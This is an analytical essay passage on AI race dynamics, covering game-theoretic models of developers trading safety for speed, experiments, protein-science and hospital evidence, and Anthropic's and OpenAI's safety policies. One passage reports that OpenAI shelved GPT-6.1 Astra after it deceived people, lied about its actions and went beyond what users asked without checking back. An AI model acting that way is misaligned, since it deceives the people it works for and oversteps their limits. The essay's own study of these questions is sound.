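*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents an evolutionary model in which pairs of developers race over many rounds. It assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best strategy. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step each round. An unsafe one skips them and advances *v* steps, but a disaster wipes out its gains with probability *p*. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

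In a race where the prize is near and much bigger than the profits along the way, two unsafe developers finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone is therefore better off with safety when *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so copying spreads unsafe behaviour unless 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, a much stricter condition.

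For example, if unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, universal safety is better for everyone once the chance of disaster passes 33 per cent, but unsafe behaviour keeps spreading until that chance reaches about 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, skipping precautions is better for everyone even after counting the disasters, so forcing developers to be safe would make them worse off.

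In this model, and in the two-company version of the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. In the two-company version, the unsafe choice brings a larger reward in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the eventual winner suffers a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which volunteers played a race of this kind, and a few conditional strategies were enough to reproduce their behaviour. These models fit a company that ships a faulty product better than a state whose AI escapes all control, because in the second case careful rivals suffer too.

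### Choosing a speed over time

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, and a model that includes this can have more than one stable outcome. Fudenberg and Koh built such a model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow down until safety research caught up.

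Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that people know how to handle safely, called the safety line here, rises at a constant speed *g*, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below this line. Once it goes above the line, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, can increase with the distance above the line.

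A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, profit rises at a proportional rate of 2 with the firm's own capability and falls at a proportional rate of 1 with its rival's, and the safety line rises at half the maximum speed.

Suppose the firms are level on the line. They can pace, advancing together at the speed of the line, or race. Racing adds 0.5 units of capability per unit of time to each firm, so profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger, and no agreement to pace forever can last.

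Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of the line, the leader avoids the hazard for a while but gives up growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1. This is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1. The example therefore has three regions:

- Below 0.5, only racing is stable.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and perpetual racing isn't.

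In general, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *α* is the gain from a firm's own capability and *β* is the loss from its rival's. The relevant hazard is the "effective" hazard, the constant rate at which racing from the line would cause the same loss as it does under the changing hazard.

In the middle region both firms prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing from a level start is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.34. A leader that waits for its rival to catch up gets 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the beginning. This small loss is enough to deter a leader that expects its rival to keep racing, but the same leader would slow down if it expected the rival to stop racing after catching up.

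In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the firm that is behind always races until it catches up. This requires the leader to give up its lead, so a government that wants to restrain AI and also stay ahead can't follow the strategy.

The firms also keep racing if capability starts far above the safety line, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

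Above the upper boundary, premise 8 fails in this model. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader's own system is the source of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and suggest only that the results might apply to the United States and China. A government that cares more about relative power than profit would have a higher *β*. That would lower the boundary at which pacing becomes possible, because the government would gain less from a race in which both sides advance equally.

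### Why labs hurry, and by how much

A developer may hurry because it wants results soon, because others will bear most of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tried to measure how much each reason matters.

The model covers three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it on reaching each capability level, but also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps some value and one wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning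 the prize over that rival by 2.5.

Gan gives each lab a hurdle, the reduction in total hazard it requires before it will accept one more month of delay. Labs acting together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which compensates them for getting their money later. A racing lab's hurdle is 0.5 percentage points higher because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and another 7.5 points higher because it wants to beat its rivals. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if this reduces the hazard by about 8.3 per cent.

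The table shows the results when either motive is absent. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival times to the research share in that row.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs count all the danger they add, but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
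| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it happens before the labs count all the danger they add, but only 39 per cent if it happens afterwards, an average of 65 per cent. Each motive has a modest effect alone, but together they are very strong, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed.

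These figures rest on assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs behave that way, not how strong it is. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average contribution falls to 44 per cent. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes labs settle on spending half their computing power this way.

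The common rule would also halt almost all capability research for nearly six years, and the model does not count what customers would lose. If the rule could delay the finish by only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

Racing labs can offset part of the benefit of more safety spending by doing more capability research. When every lab's safety share in Gan's model rose from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, racing labs raised their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe fell to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety share. Agreements that audit safety but don't limit speed, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, therefore leave labs with an incentive to hurry.

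### One lab's restraint

Gan also calculated that if only one lab adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained lab's own caution. By Gan's formula for the combined hazard, the chance would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals had not reacted.

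A drop of 18 points is a large benefit for one participant to produce, so the model doesn't support the idea that restraint by one side is useless. But by Gan's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1 per cent, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth. Its rivals' payoffs roughly double, so each lab would prefer that one of the others show restraint.

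Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. Gan finds that when all labs behave nearly alike, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that every surviving lab keeps, where *N* is the number of labs. This multiple is 0 for two labs, so the rival always slows down a little. It is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so with four labs, rivals speed up unless the prize is very large. The 2016 model's calculation about quitting also worked with two teams but failed with a third close behind, so restraint by one side seems most promising when there are effectively only two sides.

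*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about commitments. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one firm convincingly commits to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off, according to a University of Chicago summary (UChicago Harris, 2026). Making such a commitment credible is hard for a firm and harder for a secret agency.

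They also found that splitting the same resources among more firms puts more of the total into speed and makes disaster more likely. In the main version of Gan's model, each added lab brings its own computing power, and the risk also rises, from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. Giving each firm more computing power can lower the danger when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they spend some of it on safety, but raises the danger when there are more. Limiting access to chips could therefore make a race between two or three developers more dangerous.

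According to UChicago Harris, the model also allows that a public project designed to put safety before speed could be a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. A secret agency project would have difficulty making firms more cautious, because competitors can't respond to a commitment they don't know about.

### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a model that first appeared in December 2025 to explain why a government might deploy a system it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

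Two states each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the state gains its value, *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs both states *K*. In the simplest case the loser gets no share of the gains. The payoffs are:

- For the first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*K* − *I*
- For the other: −(1 − *π*)*K*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*K*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state therefore prefers to go first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

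For example, let *π* = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *K* = 10. Going first beats going second once *V* exceeds 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds 12. The suicide region therefore runs from *V* = 2 to *V* = 12. Doubling *K*, the harm from a catastrophe, to 20 raises the upper limit to 22 but leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making anyone more careful.

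The cancellation depends on what a state thinks will happen if it waits. Tan's payoff for going second assumes that the other state deploys. In the example with *V* = 6, going first is worth −3 and going second is worth −5, so a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy should go first. But if neither deploys, both get 0, so a state that expects its rival to wait should also wait rather than deploy and get −3. Mutual waiting is then also stable in this simple comparison, much as racing and pacing are both stable in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

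Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, because the model describes a race that has already started. This is reasonable for two states in the last weeks before deployment, if each is convinced that the other is about to move, but not for a government deciding years earlier whether to start an agency project, since its decision might affect whether a rival project exists. The assumption that the second state gets nothing is also extreme. In this example, the model's suicide region would disappear if the loser were guaranteed a share of about 45 per cent.

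Tan's other proposed remedy is a deposit that a state or company forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *K* to remove the problem completely, and nobody could pay that if *K* is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

The model also covers the common belief that one's own side is more careful. Suppose a state thinks that its system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. Going first then seems to prevent some of the danger, and Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". It equals *K* times the difference between the two probabilities. In the example the premium is 1, which exactly covers the cost of deployment, so the state would prefer to go first if the system had any positive value to it. The worse the possible catastrophe, the more such a state hurries, and if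 each state believes it is the more careful one, both hurry.

### Why the models disagree about secrecy

In the 2016 model, developers usually take more risks when they know more about their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder. These results concern different uses of information, though the first seems to favour keeping an agency project secret and the second seems to count against it.

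In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. No team can make its behaviour depend on what another team does, so information can't help them enforce an agreement. It only lets the leader see how close its nearest rival is, and the leader has to respond to any close rival because the highest score always wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxed that last assumption. In its model of two states, a higher score improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much the score matters. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when *m* is 20. The 2016 model is the limit as *m* goes to infinity.

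When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. The Manhattan Project shows how ignorance can speed up a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

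Decisiveness is hard to judge for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, because developers then know how to turn effort into results. This condition fits a larger version of a familiar kind of model better than a system that needs a new idea.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces because it knows its rival will start racing if it sees a breach. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's progress only after a delay, when a new AI model goes on sale. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout the delay, and the lead is permanent by the time its rival reacts.

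With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety line, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time. Pacing can last if firms see each other's progress sooner than that. With a longer delay, a firm benefits from cheating because it can gain a hidden lead of more than 0.3 units of capability before anyone responds. Secrecy matters only in the middle region, where the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, pacing fails regardless of the delay, and above 1 it can last regardless of the delay.

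An agency project creates a long delay of this kind, since the agency may never sell its model. Rivals that suspect such a project have to allow for a lead they can't see, even if the agency is holding back. Armstrong and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that secrecy can make it harder to build trust between teams that need an agreement.

Tan's model suggests that the effect of monitoring can change during a race. Early on, a state that can verify its rival is years from deployment has no reason to rush. Near the end, a trailing state may learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

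A government's best policy on secrecy therefore depends on whether it is still trying to restrain the race. Publishing exact capabilities could make both sides less careful if no agreement is possible, the race is very decisive and the rivals are nearly level. But if the government wants rivals to slow down too, they need to see whether it is keeping its word. An inspector could report that a project had stayed below an agreed limit without saying how far below. Rivals would then know that the project was complying but not how close the race was. The inspector would still have to report a breach, and that news could restart the race.

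## Evidence on how competition affects safety investment

Nobody can run controlled trials on governments, so the evidence on whether racing reduces safety investment comes from other competitors: players in an experiment, scientists, hospitals and AI companies.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest to a controlled test. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Players competed against a stranger in pairs, acting as rival companies racing for technological supremacy. They earned £2 for taking part and up to £5 more depending on how they did.

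In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 if the other player chose safe development and 2 if they chose unsafe, compared with 0.6 to 1 for a safe choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

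A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Under these rules, a player could expect to earn the following in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| Points earned by a player who is | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
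|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, against the same | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, two reckless players did far worse than two careful ones. But a player who made a single unsafe move against a careful rival won the whole prize at little risk, unless the rival saw the move and responded.

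Players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent group only after seeing the first results. They had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but people were not. They had also expected a taste for gambling, measured with a separate choice between coin-flip bets, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

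The researchers also looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe move as after a safe one. But these analyses were exploratory. The researchers had not committed to them in advance, so the findings are more likely to be flukes. In the planned regression, which allowed for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the effect was about half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

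The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated to lower those odds. In a simpler regression that did not include the combination of the players' recent moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

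The experiment also can't show how much competition matters, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. Setbacks harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a government facing a secret agency project would not. At most, the experiment suggests that one state's visible corner-cutting encourages its rival to do the same.

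### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database of these shapes to measure how this competition affects the work. The database records when each team collected its data and when it submitted its result. It also includes technical scores for how detailed each result is and how well it fits the data, so judging quality doesn't depend on reputation.

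Hill and Stein examined 20,434 proteins whose shapes scientists had solved for the first time. They counted a race whenever a second team submitted its own version of a protein before the first team's became public. This measure misses races in which the loser was further behind, and it can't capture a scientist's fear of a rival who doesn't exist. They therefore also estimated each protein's importance from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Important proteins attract more teams, so scientists working on them have more reason to hurry.

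Proteins near the top of the importance scale were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom, though the chance was still only about one in ten. Scientists finished the important proteins two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter. The same laboratory heads did worse work on their important proteins than on their unimportant ones, so the cause was not simply that careless people chose famous problems.

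To account for the possibility that important proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for each protein's size, which reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These teams published only about a fifth of their results in journals and had much less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on important proteins, and the quality of their work fell much less as importance rose. Using these teams as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimated that competition made work on important proteins more than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse.

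The comparison isn't perfect, because the publicly funded groups chose easier proteins and worked differently. The most direct comparison, between proteins that were in a recorded race and those that weren't, also gives a weaker result. Proteins in a race took about five months less, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute this to their imperfect measure of racing, and they checked in two other ways. First, they found that human proteins, which are more likely to be in races because of their medical value, were also of lower quality. Second, they ran a survey that asked scientists to imagine randomly assigned levels of competition. Scientists assigned more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these results make a strong case that competition lowered quality, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

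The prize for winning doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although their work received less attention. Scientists still believe the difference in credit is large, according to *Race to the bottom*, a summary of the research from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. Governments could make a similar mistake if officials believe coming second in AI means losing everything.

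Later teams repaired most of the low-quality structures, at a total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer could likewise correct many faults after release, but not a failure that left nobody in control of the system. That difference might make a government more careful than a biologist, if its officials recognised the danger.

The publicly funded scientists did better work because they were not trying to come first, so public funding alone would not have the same effect. A state laboratory would have a similar advantage if its government wanted a safe system and did not mind being late. An agency project meant to beat China would put its staff in much the same position as the university scientists.

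### When competition improves safety

Competition can also make a service safer. In the 1990s, hospitals in England's National Health Service competed for contracts partly on price, and nobody published their death rates. Carol Propper and colleagues found that hospitals facing more competition cut waiting times, which buyers could see, but that more of their heart-attack patients died. A 2006 reform let patients choose their hospital, while the government fixed prices and published more information about quality. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then fell more where hospitals had more competitors. Other researchers have disputed how much of that improvement competition caused.

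The two periods suggest that competitors neglect the kinds of safety their customers can't see. A company that buys an AI model will notice if it deletes files, invents facts or ignores instructions, and may switch to another supplier. It is much less likely to notice that the model could help a skilled attacker make a weapon, or that the developer's own staff could lose control of the next version. Commercial competition could therefore increase investment in some kinds of safety while reducing it in the kinds that matter most for preventing a catastrophe. A secret project has no outside customers to notice even ordinary faults.

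### Anthropic's change of policy

AI companies' records are more directly relevant than the findings on proteins or hospitals, but they are weaker evidence because there are only a few companies and nobody can observe what each would have done without rivals. The most discussed case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to hold back even if its rivals did not.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a specified level of capability, such as being able to help someone produce a biological weapon. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause training or delay release, whatever its competitors were doing. However, a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent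 ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

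| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until Anthropic's protections are at least as good as theirs |
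| A competitor has adopted a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The appendix has no commitment to delay when a competitor with weak protections is close behind, which is the situation most central to the argument about racing. The first commitment resembles the 2016 race model, in which a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions.

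The second commitment requires strong evidence about every competitor. If a government agency were running a project that might soon produce such a model, Anthropic could not know whether the project was safe, or perhaps even that it existed. One suspected project could therefore release the company from this commitment. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

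The new policy also added checks on Anthropic, which must publish a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why its old approach had run into difficulty. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Only some of these difficulties come from competition, since a developer with no rivals would still have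 had trouble interpreting the tests and guarding the weights.

Anthropic also said that under the old policy it had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at a reasonable cost and without waiting for anyone else. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version. This is some evidence that one company's restraint can spread, although governments were also pressing companies to publish such policies, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

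Chris Painter of METR saw an early draft of the new policy. He told Time magazine that he approved of its emphasis on publishing risks, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Others noted that the policy came while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. The company said the two matters were unrelated.

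Critics can also argue that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before that moment came. The company acknowledged that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and continuing. Its defenders can reply that leaving in place a promise it expected to break would have been worse. Either way, the case shows that a developer unusually concerned about safety was unwilling to commit to unilateral restraint. It doesn't show whether Anthropic went on to spend less on safety, or how much less. Competition is also a more respectable reason to move fast than profit, so the company's own explanation isn't enough to establish how much each contributed.

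### OpenAI's record

OpenAI had adopted a similar rule in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

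That last condition limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose developers' safeguards are scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI is at 8, and a competitor releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 2. If OpenAI judged that lowering its own safeguards added little to the overall risk, it could drop to 3 and still be more careful than the competitor. If every developer had such a rule, the least careful one would greatly influence the rest.

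The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One tester had six months with GPT-4, while some people testing o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but a person may need weeks to discover a danger that nobody thought to test for.

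In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which it had created less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had inside knowledge of the company, but he was leaving after a disagreement and soon joined Anthropic. Companies also reorganise teams for ordinary reasons, and some of the researchers continued similar work elsewhere in OpenAI.

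In 2026 OpenAI twice publicly put safety ahead of speed. In August it paused parts of its work on a new model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's framework.

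OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had ever made widely available, on 3 September, just over three weeks after Axios reported the pause. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had strengthened the protections against harmful hacking and limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI therefore did delay the release, but only briefly.

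OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. The company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal story.

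This is good evidence against the claim that developers in a race always release whatever they have. OpenAI had strong competitors, and it shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without waiting for any of them to do the same. But it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and two smaller models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Customers would also have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A business won't want to give its accounts to a model that lies about what it has done, however clever it is. Shelving the model may have been good for both safety and profits, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a hidden danger threatened only people outside the company.

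A similar but smaller case occurred earlier, in July 2025, when OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed more safety tests (PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025)). It published the weights the following month. A company has a special reason to be cautious before publishing weights, because it can't recall them once other people have copied them.

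### How much developers spend on safety

The argument's last premise is about quantities, so the best test would compare developers' safety spending before and after competition increased. The available figures are too poor for this comparison.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company added computing power. After a tenfold increase, for example, it would have been 2 per cent.

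Estimates of safety staff are also rough. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He had left some months earlier and was estimating from outside, and OpenAI had other people working on more immediate risks. Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, counted about 600 people worldwide doing technical safety research full-time in 2025. His count depends heavily on which organisations and kinds of work he included.

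Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 per cent of AI research articles in the years up to the early 2020s were about safety. That figure covers universities as well as companies. It leaves out companies' unpublished research, so a laboratory that stopped publishing its safety research for fear of helping rivals would appear to have cut that research.

The figures also depend on what counts as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests clearly counts, but training it to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could move such work into or out of its safety budget without changing what anyone did. Safety spending can also rise while its share of the budget falls, because these companies have grown so quickly. Nobody can tell from these figures whether competition has reduced safety investment, or by how much. Security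 agencies are even harder to assess because their budgets are mostly secret.

### From companies to states

A company that falls behind its competitors may lose sales or go bankrupt, but a government may fear that falling behind will leave it unable to defend its country. That fear could lead it to accept risks that a company's lawyers would not allow. On the other hand, a government can fund a project that earns nothing for years, and it doesn't have to release a product every few months to keep investors.

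The space race shows that states can respond to competition in different ways. In January 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts during a test on the launch pad. NASA flew no astronauts for about twenty months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and still landed people on the Moon first. Three months after the fire, the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with a cosmonaut aboard, although the earlier uncrewed tests had gone badly. His parachute failed and he died. Both programmes had been in a hurry before their accidents, but NASA's accident was public and Congress held hearings. A secret agency might not face that pressure, and a serious AI failure might not leave it time for a redesign.

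Even good figures on a state's safety investment would not show how safe its system was. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, partly for safety reasons, developed a way to train AI on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. The method later helped to turn language models into useful chatbots such as ChatGPT, which intensified the commercial race. Some of the most effective precautions, such as keeping a system off a network or waiting a month for test results, take very little staff time or computing power. The tests on GPT-6.1 Astra prevented its release only because managers were willing to act on them. An agency could double its testing budget and be no safer if its director intended to use the system whatever the testers found.

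## What happened when one state held back in the past

States have held back from weapons that a rival could still build, and archives and memoirs now show how some of those rivals responded and why. These records are the most direct evidence on whether rivals carry on when one government drops out. The five cases below come from the history of nuclear and biological weapons. The important questions in each are what the state gave up, whether its rivals could see that it had, what they did next, and why.

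### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, and adding more fuel can make it more powerful. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present still opposed it.

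Six of the committee's members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb, which they feared might become an instrument of genocide. They didn't think American work on the bomb would deter the Soviet Union from building one. If the Soviets ever used one, they argued, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the same report, the committee recommended studying ways to make more bomb material and stepping up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not proposing restraint in general.

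The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a serious breach without inspectors, because a rival could do the calculations in secret but would have to test its weapon. The committee had explained that only a full test would show whether a design worked.

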